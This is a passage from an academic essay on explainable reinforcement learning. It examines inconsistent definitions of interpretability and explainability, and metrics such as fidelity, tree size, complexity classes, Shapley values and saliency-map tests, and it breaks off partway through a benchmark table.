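Two papers could agree on the facts about D and still describe it in opposite terms. Under the definitions of Glanois and colleagues, a robot that produces such sentences is explainable but not interpretable. Under those of Krajna and colleagues, it is interpretable, because it presents a result in understandable terms, but not explainable, because nobody could use the sentences to work out the network's outputs.

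Vouros would apply neither word to D, because his scheme requires the content of an explanation to come from an interpretable model. The language model behind D learned its sentences from human operators, so it supplies only the form of an explanation. Qing and colleagues could also object, since they expect an extrinsic explanation to contain what the agent took into account. If the network had reacted to the hour of day, a sentence about the battery would not meet that condition.

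Glanois and colleagues' definition has no such condition. They describe explanations as attempts to "clarify, justify, or rationalize" a black box's decisions, and a false sentence can do at least two of these. Milani and colleagues warn against rationalisations that are plausible but not valid, because they may increase people's trust without giving any basis for it. But this warning appears in their review of methods, and their definition of post-hoc interpretability would still cover the false sentence. Bekkemoen similarly lists fidelity among the properties that an explanation may have to varying degrees. On that view, a sentence that attributes the robot's decision to the battery, when it was based on the hour of day, is still an explanation, though a poor one.

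## Why no shared vocabulary has formed

Survey authors can propose definitions, but the researchers who publish new methods decide which ones come into use. Ten method papers from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how those researchers use the terms. They are a small convenience sample, so they can show that a usage exists but not how common it is.

### Ten recent papers

Five of the ten papers have "interpretable" or "interpretability" in the title, four have "explainable" or "explainability", and one has "explanations". Readers can infer little about a paper's method from which word it uses. For example, *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) both copy a trained policy into a decision tree.

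At least three of the papers take a definition from an earlier work. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) defines interpretability as the intrinsic transparency of a model's structure and operation, and explainability as post-hoc techniques that give insight into a trained model. Glanois and colleagues make much the same distinction, but *ReShap* credits it to a 2025 method paper by Li, Siddique and Cao, whose technique it extends.

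Their own method falls on both sides of that distinction. A deep RL agent learns to play a game such as *Ms. Pac-Man*. The researchers then record its choices over 1,000 episodes and fit a decision tree or a regression model to the record. They call the result an interpretable policy, although it is a copy made after training, like Object C. A neural network condenses the game screen into 16 numbers, and the tree branches on those, so a person could follow every branch and still need to find out what the numbers measure. The paper's review of earlier work also uses "explainability" more narrowly, to mean the analysis of how training data influence what a policy learns.

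*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) explicitly adopts Glanois and colleagues' definition of interpretability and adds the condition that the model must be justifiable within its domain. Suppose the delivery robot had a fourth rule telling it to charge whenever the parcel is light. The robot would still be interpretable under the original definition because anyone could read the rule, but it would fail the added condition because no engineer could justify it. The paper defines its main term unusually clearly, but in doing so it adds another definition to those already in use.

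*Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System* (Hinkenhuis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) takes the third borrowed definition, of interpretability, from Puiutta and Veith. The paper studies a system that predicts which students are at risk of failing a course, using records about each student that an RL agent selects. Its definition keeps Puiutta and Veith's requirement that people can predict the model's behaviour but drops their mention of non-expert users.

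A few sentences later, Hinkenhuis and colleagues write "intrinsic explainability" where Puiutta and Veith would have written "intrinsic interpretability". They adopted Puiutta and Veith's definition but not their proposal to use one word for everything. Their tests don't follow the definition either. One test measures how much the agent concentrates on a few records, and the other measures how consistently it ranks them across two halves of the test data. Neither test measures whether a teacher could predict what the system will do.

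Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, use "explainability" for both readable agents and post-hoc methods. They attribute intrinsic explainability to agents that are "inherently interpretable by design", such as decision trees, and so explain one disputed word with another. They cite surveys for these categories but don't define explainability itself. *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* (2026) also counts both post-hoc explanation and a readable policy structure as explainability.

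Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025) do the reverse in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. They discuss the need for interpretable RL under the heading "Explainability in Reinforcement Learning". Their method leaves the neural network unchanged and searches for starting positions from which the agent will behave in varied and revealing ways. It scores each resulting run, or trajectory, for interpretability, based partly on how many places the agent visits and how much the run differs from those already chosen. Glanois and colleagues would call this explainability, because the policy itself is no easier to read.

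Two papers about decision trees tie interpretability to the shape of the tree. One of them, *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, uses the number of leaves, the end points where the tree outputs an action, as a proxy for interpretability. It justifies its preference for trees by citing Freitas and Lipton for the claim that human-subject studies consistently found trees more interpretable than neural policies. But Lipton's best-known paper on interpretability reports no such study and denies that trees are inherently interpretable.

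*Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) trains trees in which each split depends mainly on a few inputs. It describes the tree as an inspectable form of the policy "that is actually deployed". Object C does not fit that description, because the network still runs the robot.

The tenth paper, *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), extracts a program in the logic language Prolog from a trained network. It uses "explainable" for the research field and "interpretable" for the extracted program.

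### A distinction that two surveys did not make

Definitions also change when authors report each other's work. Qing et al. write that many works, including those by Milani et al. and by Puiutta and Veith, divide the explainability of RL into "explainability" and "interpretability". They describe explainability as producing explanations for users, and interpretability as an agent being readable by itself.

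Puiutta and Veith's survey proposes "interpretability" as the only term, so it does not distinguish interpretability from explainability. It divides methods into intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability, and the 2022 preprint by Milani and colleagues uses the same two categories. Qing and colleagues seem to have renamed them, calling intrinsic interpretability "interpretability" and post-hoc interpretability "explainability".

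The new names also reverse part of the meaning. Puiutta and Veith used "interpretability" to cover presentation to lay users, whereas the later account uses "explainability" for serving the user. Anyone who knew the 2020 survey only through this passage would attach its main idea to the wrong word.

The mistake is in the labels, not the methods. Both earlier surveys separate readable agents from explanations added afterwards, and Qing and colleagues describe Puiutta and Veith's categories correctly in their introduction.

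Other citations contain similar slips. Qing and colleagues also credit Kim and colleagues with defining "explainability" as the degree to which people can consistently predict a model's result. But the 2016 paper by Kim, Khanna and Koyejo defined "interpretable", and its definition required correct and efficient prediction. Puiutta and Veith cite Lipton as using "transparency" as a synonym for "interpretability", though he treated transparency as only one part of it.

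### Synonyms and private distinctions

Recent papers provide a test of the two reasons that Puiutta and Veith suggested for the inconsistent terms, synonyms and unstated distinctions.

Papers that use different terms as synonyms are easy to find. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) describes extending "explainability" to RL as a way to enhance "transparency", then credits a method that extracts decision trees with aiding "human interpretability". The passage doesn't suggest that the three words have different meanings. Altmann and colleagues also switch freely between "explainability" and "interpretability".

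Private distinctions are harder to detect, because their only sign would be a consistent pattern in how an author uses the words. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* and *TREX* may show such a pattern. Both mostly use "explainable" and "explainability" for the field and its methods, and "interpretable" for a policy or an agent. This usage may separate an activity from its product, or it may just repeat the field's usual name. The papers in the sample that clearly intend a distinction, *ReShap* and the wind farm paper, state it openly. On this evidence, synonyms explain more of the confusion than private distinctions do.

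Both explanations start from the lack of an agreed definition, but neither explains why it continued after 2020, even though Puiutta and Veith's survey that year and several later ones published definitions anyone could have adopted.

### Terms made for supervised learning

XRL researchers took most of their vocabulary from work on supervised learning. *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (2020) describes two routes to interpretability in supervised learning, explaining a black box afterwards or learning a readable model from the start, and says that "a similar categorization exists" in RL. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021) says that ideas for making RL explainable are limited and often borrowed from the literature on machine learning interpretability. Milani and colleagues trace the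 growth of interest in XRL to a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The programme at first focused more narrowly on supervised learning and later included RL.

Borrowing is still common. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* draws on what it calls standard interpretable machine learning literature for its two displays. The "global interpretability" display maps how a decision tree divides the possible angles and speeds of a pole that the agent has to balance. The "local interpretability" display highlights the chain of if-then steps behind a single action.

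The borrowed categories do not fit RL exactly. For supervised learning, the 2020 paper counts a readable imitation of a black box as a post-hoc explanation. For RL, it lists three kinds of work instead of two: explaining a learned policy, learning a readable policy by imitating a network, and learning a readable policy from scratch. Imitation needs its own category because the copy can control the machine in place of the network. As with the programs of Verma and colleagues, the terms "intrinsic" and "post-hoc" do not indicate whether it does. This omission causes the problem with *ReShap*'s definitions.

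Qing and colleagues consider the general XAI categories inappropriate for XRL, because supervised models make predictions from data while RL agents interact with an environment to collect rewards. They replace them with categories based on the parts of RL. But their definition of explainability still uses the distinction from general XAI between what designers build in and what they add afterwards.

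XRL borrowed its terms from research on supervised learning, so it began with words that were already disputed and that suit single predictions better than long sequences of actions. Borrowing cannot be the whole reason no shared vocabulary has formed, because researchers on supervised learning never agreed on the words either.

### Several things to explain

Users of a supervised model mainly ask how an input is linked to an output. People can ask more kinds of questions about the delivery robot: why it is charging now, why it took a certain route this morning, how it generally handles a low battery, which rewards it is pursuing, or what happened in training to make it prefer one charger over another. An answer to one of these questions may not help with the others.

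Survey authors disagree about how to divide such questions. Milani and colleagues use three categories. The first, feature importance, covers the parts of a state that affect a single action. The second covers the learning process and the Markov decision process (MDP), the formal description of an RL problem by its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The third, policy-level explanations, covers long-term behaviour.

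Qing and colleagues use four categories: the agent model, the reward, the state and the task. The task category covers agents that break a task into smaller ones. Dazeley and colleagues instead base their framework on the causal model of lay explanation from psychology. Qing and colleagues call that framework clear and rigorous, but note that existing methods deal mostly with perception and action, so the full version has little to classify.

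Saulières found no consensus on a taxonomy and built a new one. It classifies methods by what they explain (a policy, a particular sequence of events or a particular action) and how they explain it.

Surveys can therefore classify the same method very differently. The table shows how four surveys classify three approaches: the programs that Verma and colleagues fit to a neural network, reward decomposition (splitting a reward into named parts), and hierarchical policies, in which a high-level policy chooses among low-level skills. A dash means the survey does not list the approach.

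| Approach | Puiutta and Veith | Milani and colleagues | Qing and colleagues | Saulières |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that imitate a network | Intrinsic, global | Feature importance | Agent model | Policy |
| Reward decomposition | Post-hoc, global | Learning process and MDP | Reward | Action |
| Hierarchical policies | Intrinsic, local | — | Task | Policy |

Qing and colleagues criticise Milani and colleagues for using overlapping categories. One example is the programs in the first row, which are classed under feature importance although they also describe an agent's long-term goals. The criticism is fair, because a readable policy both gives the reason for each action and describes the agent's behaviour as a whole. Saulières faced the same difficulty and chose to class methods that produce readable policies as explanations of the policy, because the readable policy is their main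 result.

The other example is weaker. Qing and colleagues argue that methods which summarise an agent's behaviour through selected experiences also identify training points, and so belong in two categories. Milani and colleagues had already explained in their preprint that summaries use whole trajectories to describe long-term behaviour, whereas methods that identify training points look for individual steps in training that influenced what the agent learned. The categories depend on a method's aim, so two methods with similar techniques can belong in different ones.

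These disagreements affect the vocabulary because "explainable" and "interpretable" do not specify what a person should understand. *TREX*, by Rajapakse and colleagues, explains patterns of behaviour. In one of its test environments, a simulated two-legged robot has to balance speed against energy use, and long leaps make it faster but use more energy. *TREX* groups such behaviours, retrains an imitation of the agent with one group left out, and measures how the balance shifts. A user could learn from this how much the leaps affect that balance without knowing why the robot leapt at a given moment.

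Saulières extends the terms "intrinsic" and "post-hoc" further by applying them to the MDP. A method counts as intrinsic if it starts with a readable MDP, and as post-hoc if it converts an unreadable MDP into a readable one. A robot could then have an intrinsic explanation of its surroundings even though an unreadable neural network makes its decisions.

Researchers could still share a definition despite having many things to explain. They could agree to specify what is interpretable, and to whom, whenever they use the word "interpretable". Saulières's first question already covers one of these two details. The variety explains why a definition copied from supervised learning fits badly, but not why nobody has established a better one.

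### Separate communities and the lack of a penalty

Researchers come to XRL from different fields and bring their own standards. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) combines explainable RL with research on teaching mathematics. It aims to make policies "understandable to humans" and builds on work that teaches policies to people through increasingly difficult demonstrations and remedial lessons for misconceptions. An engineer who wants a controller to be justifiable within the field of wind power has a different standard.

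Some work counts as explainable even though its authors had other goals. Saulières lists 20 works on hierarchical policies, 12 of which focus on interpretability. Researchers originally developed such policies to improve performance and help agents cope with new tasks, so they had no reason to define XAI terms.

But the communities are not isolated from each other. The wind farm paper and *ReShap* both cite the survey by Glanois and colleagues, *From Black Box to Executable Logic* cites the one by Milani and colleagues, and Hinkenhuis and colleagues cite both Puiutta and Veith and Glanois and colleagues. These authors know where to find definitions, but only some use them, and separation between fields doesn't explain the difference.

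A simpler explanation is that authors lose nothing by leaving a term undefined. Qing and colleagues list 21 works on agents meant to be readable on their own, many of them from leading conferences such as ICML and NeurIPS, and record in a table how each was evaluated. All 21 report the agent's performance and describe the explanation, for example by printing the learned program. For 18, the table records no other kind of evaluation. Only one work tested whether people could predict what the agent would do.

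Readers may accept a description of this kind without a definition. If a paper prints a short list of rules, they can see that it is short and may accept it as interpretable. The paper would need a definition only to show that one policy is more interpretable than another, or that a long list of rules is still interpretable. This does not prove that reviewers overlook missing definitions, since none of these works compared accepted papers with rejected ones. But this explanation fits the facts better than the other causes do. It explains why definitions have been available for years but are not in general use, and why careful papers such as the wind farm paper define their terms while others on similar methods do not.

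### The InterpPol workshop and the standards bodies

Three PhD students and a professor tried to organise an agreement on terms through a workshop. It took place in Amherst, Massachusetts, on 9 August 2024 (InterpPol, *Workshop on Interpretable Policies in Reinforcement Learning @ RLC-2024*, 2024). In the paper announcing it, Kohler and colleagues called the lack of definitions and of a common paradigm the biggest challenge in interpretable RL.

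They asked how explainability differs from interpretability, whether anyone should develop explainable agents for uses where transparency isn't essential, and what readable policies offer that neural networks do not. They also asked which training methods suit readable policies, how to give such policies meaningful inputs, and how to compare policies of different types, such as a decision tree and a program.

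The organisers already assumed an answer to the opening question in their own paper, which equates interpretability with "intrinsic explainability" and so makes it one kind of explainability. Glanois and colleagues, whom the paper cites, treat interpretability and explainability as separate.

Kohler and colleagues hoped to draft a position paper on standards during the workshop, and planned an online discussion group and a series of seminars. But the event's format gave them no way to impose a vocabulary. According to InterpPol's *call for papers* (2024), the organizers would publish no proceedings, accept previously published work, and ask reviewers to focus on correctness and fit to the topics.

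The organisers' influence on the recent papers shows more in methods than in definitions. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* uses a 2024 technique by Kohler and colleagues to turn networks into trees. Qian and colleagues follow a 2025 protocol from the same group, in which people work out an agent's next action from its readable policy. But Qian and colleagues take their definitions of the two words from Li, Siddique and Cao.

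Standards bodies such as ISO/IEC and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also publish terminology for AI, but there is little sign that XRL researchers have adopted it. Kohler and colleagues and Hinkenhuis and colleagues both discuss what interpretability means, yet neither paper cites anything from ISO/IEC or NIST. Two papers are too few to show whether this is true of the whole field.

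### Whether the field needs one vocabulary

The field may not need a common vocabulary if authors state what they mean. Rudin holds that no single definition of interpretability can serve every field, and the same could be true within XRL, where a wind farm engineer and a mathematics teacher want different things. Milani and colleagues left the meaning of both words to the papers they covered, but could still sort 49 of those papers by what they explain. Saulières sorted more than 250 papers the same way without first settling what the words mean.

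An author can also describe a result without the disputed words. For Object C, it would be enough to write that a decision tree picks the same action as the robot's network in 95 of 100 new states, that the network still runs the robot, and that nobody has yet tested whether mechanics can use the tree. Readers could then apply their preferred definition, and calling the robot "interpretable" would add no information and could be misunderstood.

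This works for people who read the whole paper, but many readers see only the title or another author's summary, where the word appears without its definition. Puiutta and Veith stated their definition in italics and gave reasons for it, yet a later survey credited them with a distinction they had tried to abolish. If authors keep their own definitions, those who cite them have to quote the definition along with the word. Quoting definitions is still not enough to combine evidence from several studies. Suppose one team measures interpretability by counting the leaves of a decision tree and another by asking people to predict the agent's next action. Even if both define the word clearly, nobody can combine their results until someone finds out whether people predict better from trees with fewer leaves.

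## Formal definitions and measures computed without people

Researchers can make several measurements without recruiting anyone, such as counting the leaves of a decision tree, and a program can apply them to thousands of policies. Each measurement captures part of what some authors mean by interpretability, explainability or transparency. These measurements don't capture understandability as Heuillet and colleagues define it, because it depends partly on the person reading the explanation, and measuring that part requires an experiment with people.

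### Fidelity and what the surrogate earns

Qing and colleagues described fidelity as a distance between two policies. The simplest version counts disagreements. If π is the network's policy, π̂ is the surrogate's, and the states s come from a chosen set of test states, then

D(π, π̂) = the share of test states in which π(s) ≠ π̂(s)

and fidelity is 1 − D.

Suppose engineers shorten Object C, the tree that imitates the delivery robot's network, to fit on one page. The shorter tree agrees with the network in 92 of 100 test states, so D is 0.08 and fidelity is 92%. In all eight disagreements, the battery is nearly flat, and the tree's output is to set out while the network's is to charge.

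The engineers now let the tree run the robot. To keep the sums short, let γ be 1, so that waiting costs nothing. The network charges whenever it needs to and always delivers, so its average return is 10 points a round. Say that one round in five brings the robot to one of the eight states, and that two trips in three fail on such a battery. Those rounds earn ⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × (−20) = −10 on average, and the tree's average return is

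0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6

If the tree had instead charged in eight states where the battery was already full, its fidelity would still be 92%, but its average return would be 10.

D doesn't account for how often each state comes up or how many points a wrong choice loses. The low-battery states made up 8% of the test states but came up in 20% of the rounds, so D depends on which states the engineers test. A wrong choice loses 20 points on a nearly flat battery and none on a full one, and 0.2 × 20 gives the 4 points that the tree lost.

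Some training methods account for how much return a wrong action loses. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) describes one by Bastani and colleagues that weights each training state by V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), the gap between the network's expected return in that state and the return after the worst possible action. For the robot, the weight is 20 when the battery is nearly flat and 0 when it is full.

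Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, measured fidelity and play performance separately. Their surrogate, the linear model U-tree, is a decision tree with a small linear formula at each leaf. It imitates the network's Q-values, not just its choices, so they measured fidelity as the average error in those values. They measured play performance as each surrogate's average reward over 100 games. The table shows results for Mountain Car, in which a car must build enough momentum to climb a hill. Rewards are negative, so a reward closer to zero is better.

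| Policy | Average error in Q-values | Average reward per game |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | — | −126.43 |
| Linear model U-tree | 0.467 | −154.57 |
| CART, a standard regression tree | 0.284 | −157.19 |
| M5 tree with a formula at each leaf | 0.183 | −178.72 |
| M5 tree with a constant at each leaf | 0.265 | −200.00 |

Of these four surrogates, the one with the largest error played best. Fidelity still matters, because two other surrogates with errors above 2.7 also played badly. On Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the U-tree had the smallest error and played best.

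Liu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the surrogates' training data, which covered the network's whole training, including its poor early decisions. The standard trees fitted all of this data equally, whereas the U-tree fitted recent decisions more closely. They point out that a surrogate is guaranteed to match the network's performance only if its fidelity is perfect.

The size of a surrogate's Q-value errors can also mislead, because the agent chooses the action with the highest value. In the robot's original example, the values for "deliver" and "charge" were 1 and 9. A surrogate that estimates 5 and 13 is off by 4 on both but still correctly chooses "charge". With a full battery and γ at 0.9, the true values are 10 and 9. A surrogate that estimates 9.4 and 9.6 wrongly chooses "charge", though each estimate is off by only 0.6.

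Fidelity fits explainability, in Glanois and colleagues' sense, better than it fits the other three disputed words, because a surrogate that doesn't match the network gives little insight into it. But fidelity doesn't measure whether people can understand the surrogate, so a second copy of the network would have a fidelity of 100% and explain nothing. Play performance corresponds to none of the four words. It shows whether the surrogate could replace the network, in which case people would be reading the policy that runs the robot.

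### Size and simplicity

Many papers treat a decision tree with fewer nodes as more interpretable. Kohler and colleagues object that a person working out one action follows a single path through the tree and never reads most of the nodes. Their 2025 paper proposes a way to measure both of Lipton's versions of simulatability without user studies. The time that a policy takes to choose one action stands for the effort of working out a decision, and its size in bytes stands for the effort of reading the whole policy.

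The two measures can disagree, because a model that is simpler to use for one decision can be longer to read in full. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves for the delivery robot would make each decision with 10 comparisons, but the whole tree would contain 1,023 questions. A very small network with six inputs, four hidden units and two outputs would need 32 multiplications for each decision, but it would consist of only 38 numbers.

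Software can run one kind of policy faster than another for reasons unrelated to complexity. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrite every policy as a plain Python program that spells out each operation in order, a step they call unfolding. An unfolded linear policy for Mountain Car has three lines of arithmetic, one for each action, followed by a few comparisons. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got nearly identical scores even when their numbers of parameters were very different.

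They applied the method to about 40,000 small policies that imitate neural networks on control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. Trees scored as more interpretable than networks when measured by decision time, but networks could score better than trees with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. The type of policy with the best balance of simplicity and reward depended on the task, with a small network doing best on a moon-landing task and a tree on *Pong*. Only policies above a certain level of simplicity solved *Pong*, which goes against the trade-off that Puiutta and Veith assumed. None of the small policies succeeded on *Seaquest*, where 180 numbers describe the state.

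Kohler and colleagues regard their measures as validated because the results agree with earlier work. Their result for time matches user studies that had found trees easier to understand than formulas, and their result for size matches Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to grasp than a deep tree. This test is lenient because, with two measures and two opposite expectations, most results would have agreed with at least one expectation. In addition, the user studies they cite tested classification models, not agents.

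How quickly a processor does a calculation is also an imperfect guide to how much effort it takes a person. A computer multiplies a speed by 0.969 almost as quickly as it compares two numbers, but a mechanic needs noticeably longer for the multiplication.

Decision time and size could serve as measures of interpretability, or of transparency in Lipton's sense of simulatability, but neither measures whether the inputs mean anything to the reader. The trees in *ReShap*, for example, could score well despite their obscure inputs. Time per decision also doesn't account for how many decisions a person would have to follow. Kohler and colleagues added up the time over whole episodes and found the same trade-offs, but they note that an episode's length can depend on the policy.

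Altmann and colleagues score demonstrations of an agent instead of the agent's policy. One part of their score, local diversity, is the number of different positions in a run divided by the number of possible positions. If a robot visits 12 of the 100 squares on a town map, the run's local diversity is 0.12. Another part, certainty, is the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took. One aim of the method is to rely less on human evaluators. Varied demonstrations could help explain an agent, but a lost robot also visits many squares, and the score doesn't measure whether a viewer learned anything.

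### How hard it is to compute an explanation

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about their decisions. The models are classifiers with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

A simplified robot fits this description. It has four inputs: whether the battery is above half, whether the customer is near, whether the parcel is heavy and whether it is daytime. It delivers if the battery is above half or the customer is near, and otherwise it charges. Suppose that the battery is low, the customer is far away, the parcel is light and it is night, so the robot charges. Three of the questions are then:

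- *Minimum change required:* how few inputs would have to change for the robot to deliver? The answer is one, either the battery or the distance.
- *Minimum sufficient reason:* what is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees charging, whatever the others are? The answer is the low battery together with the distant customer.
- *Counting completions:* if only the low battery is known, in how many of the possible situations does the robot deliver? The answer is 4 out of 8.

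Anyone can check all 16 combinations of four inputs, but 60 inputs have more than a billion billion, so the answer can't be found in practice unless the type of model allows a shortcut. Barceló and colleagues call one class of models strictly more "c-interpretable" than another for a given question if that question belongs to an easier complexity class for the first than for the second.

In the results table, "polynomial" means that the time needed to solve a problem grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the other entries, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder than NP-complete ones.

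| Question | Decision trees and related diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

These results support the common belief that neural networks are the hardest of the three to interpret, although linear models are equally hard on the counting question. Whether trees or linear models are easier depends on the question. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees. A finer analysis shows that, under standard assumptions and with limited weight precision, networks with 6 layers are more c-interpretable than networks with 36 on the minimum-change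 question.

The definition compares whole classes of models, so it can't distinguish a tree with three leaves from one with 3,000. It is also based on the worst case, which may be rare in practice. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach from single decisions to a model's overall logic. A larger gap for RL is that none of the four questions is about what happens after a decision. Whether the robot will be stranded today, for example, depends on the traffic and the next customer as well as on the policy.

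Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their notion of "interpretability" is the definitive one. They measure how much computation it takes to produce explanations for a finished model, which is closer to what Glanois and colleagues call explainability. An explanation that a computer finds quickly may still be one that nobody can follow.

### Shapley values and three things to explain

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) uses Shapley values to divide the credit for a result among the features of a state, such as battery charge and distance. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the result of a joint effort among the players. An extended version, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025), gives the example of a parliament in which two parties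 have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties together have a majority, so all three get equal credit.

For a set F of features, let v(C) be the result when only the features in the group C are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every group C that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is the gain from adding feature i to the group. The first is a weight that makes φᵢ the average gain over all the orders in which the features could become known.

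Shapley proved that only this division satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the difference between knowing every feature and knowing none. Features that always add the same amount get equal shares, and a feature that never adds anything gets zero. If two games are combined, each feature's shares combine in the same way.

These conditions determine how to divide v, but a researcher still has to choose v. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three choices:

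- *Value estimate:* v(C) is the return that the value function predicts, averaged over the states that fit the known features.
- *Behaviour:* v(C) is the probability of a particular action, averaged in the same way.
- *Performance:* v(C) is the return that the agent would really get if it had to act in this state knowing only the features in C.

A small grid shows how far a feature's Shapley value for the value estimate can differ from its Shapley value for performance. The agent can stand on four squares, identified by the coordinates x and y, and should always go north. It loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching the goal, so the return is 8 from either square in the lower row and 9 from either square in the upper row. The agent is in the lower row. If it has neither coordinate, the predicted return is the average, 8.5. Adding y lowers the prediction to 8, whether or not the agent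 already has x, so the Shapley value of y for the value estimate is −0.5. But the agent goes north whichever coordinates it has and always gets 8, so y contributes nothing to performance.

Information can also influence an agent's behaviour without improving its performance. Beechey and colleagues describe an agent that turns left at a junction if it sees a road sign and right if it doesn't, when both routes are equally short. The sign gets a large share of the credit for the turn but none for the agent's success. In a taxi simulation, knowing the passenger's destination reduced performance, because an agent that knew the destination but not where the passenger was waiting tended to drive to the destination first.

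"The battery reading mattered" could therefore be true of the delivery robot in one sense and false in another. According to the 2025 paper by Beechey and colleagues, earlier uses of Shapley values in RL often left the intended sense unclear, and none explained outcomes, the group's newer word for performance.

The method has to specify what an agent would do without one of its inputs, although in normal use the agent always has them all. Beechey and colleagues average the agent's behaviour over the states that match the known features, weighted by how often the agent visits each state. Many earlier studies used a software package that treats features as independent, so it can combine values that never occur together. The number of feature groups also doubles with each added feature. The robot's six features form 64 groups, and 30 features would form more than a billion. In *Approximating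 Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) describe the amount of computation as an obstacle to using the method and propose a faster approximation.

Shapley values count as explainability, specifically Qing and colleagues' extrinsic kind, because they add information about an agent without changing it. They show how much a feature contributed, but not why. Beechey and colleagues warn that any explanation of why is a hypothesis that needs testing. They judged their own results mainly by comparing them with what they expected from small games.

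### Testing claims drawn from saliency maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested such hypotheses for saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect an agent's output. They first checked how other researchers used the maps and found 11 papers that relied on them for a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to refute, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

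Most saliency methods, like the blurring technique of Greydanus and colleagues, change the pixels directly, which may produce an image that the game could never show. Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game instead and let the game draw the new image. They used Toybox, a version of several Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object. They also rewrote each claim so that an experiment could refute it, naming the salient object, what the agent had supposedly learned about it, and the behaviour that should follow.

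Their first test used *Breakout*, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel that the ball makes in the wall, and people have concluded that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel should remain salient wherever it is. But the tunnel became less salient when the researchers moved the wall left and more salient when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The agent's response depended on the tunnel's location, so the maps did not support a general claim about tunnels.

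The second test used *Amidar*, a maze game similar to *Pac-Man*, where the score display was often as salient as the player's character. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

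This result partly supports the maps, since the agent's play did depend on the score. But the brightness of the score on the map barely indicated how much a particular change would hurt the agent's performance.

The third test examined whether enemies in *Amidar* become more salient as they approach the player, as they seemed to when people watched the game. Over 1,000 frames, Atrey and colleagues report no correlation between distance and saliency, although their figures show that one of the five enemies became more salient as it came closer (a correlation of −0.275, very unlikely to be due to chance). When the researchers moved the enemies, that correlation shrank to −0.028, and none of the five correlations was significant.

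Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but cannot establish them. Their evidence comes from one type of agent in two games, although all three kinds of map they tested gave similar results in *Amidar*. The experiments also tested people's conclusions from the maps more than the maps themselves. A map may correctly show that certain pixels affect the network while a viewer is wrong about the reason. These tests of explainability check whether an explanation is true of the agent, but not whether a true explanation would be useful to the viewer. Each new claim also needs its own experiment.

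### XRL-Bench

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, automated the comparison of explanation methods. Their benchmark has six games, including a commercial basketball game in which 520 numbers describe the state, and seven methods that score the importance of each input. Five measures then rate the scores:

- *Masking important inputs:* the program replaces the inputs that a method calls important with zeros and records how often the agent's decision stays the same. A low number is good.
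- *Masking unimportant inputs:* the program does the same to the other inputs, and a high number is good.
- *Noise on important inputs:* the program changes the important inputs slightly at random and measures how much the network's output changes. A high number is good.
- *Noise on unimportant inputs:* the program does the same to the other inputs, and a low number is good.
- *Stability:* the program compares the change in an explanation with a small change in the input, and a low number is good.

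The first four measure fidelity, but they can rank the same methods very differently. The table shows three of the seven methods on the moon-landing game Lunar Lander, with each method's rank in brackets.

| Method | Masking important | Masking unimportant | Noise on important | Noise on unimportant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 (1st) | 0.693 (1st) | 5.258 (5th) | 4.895 (5th) |
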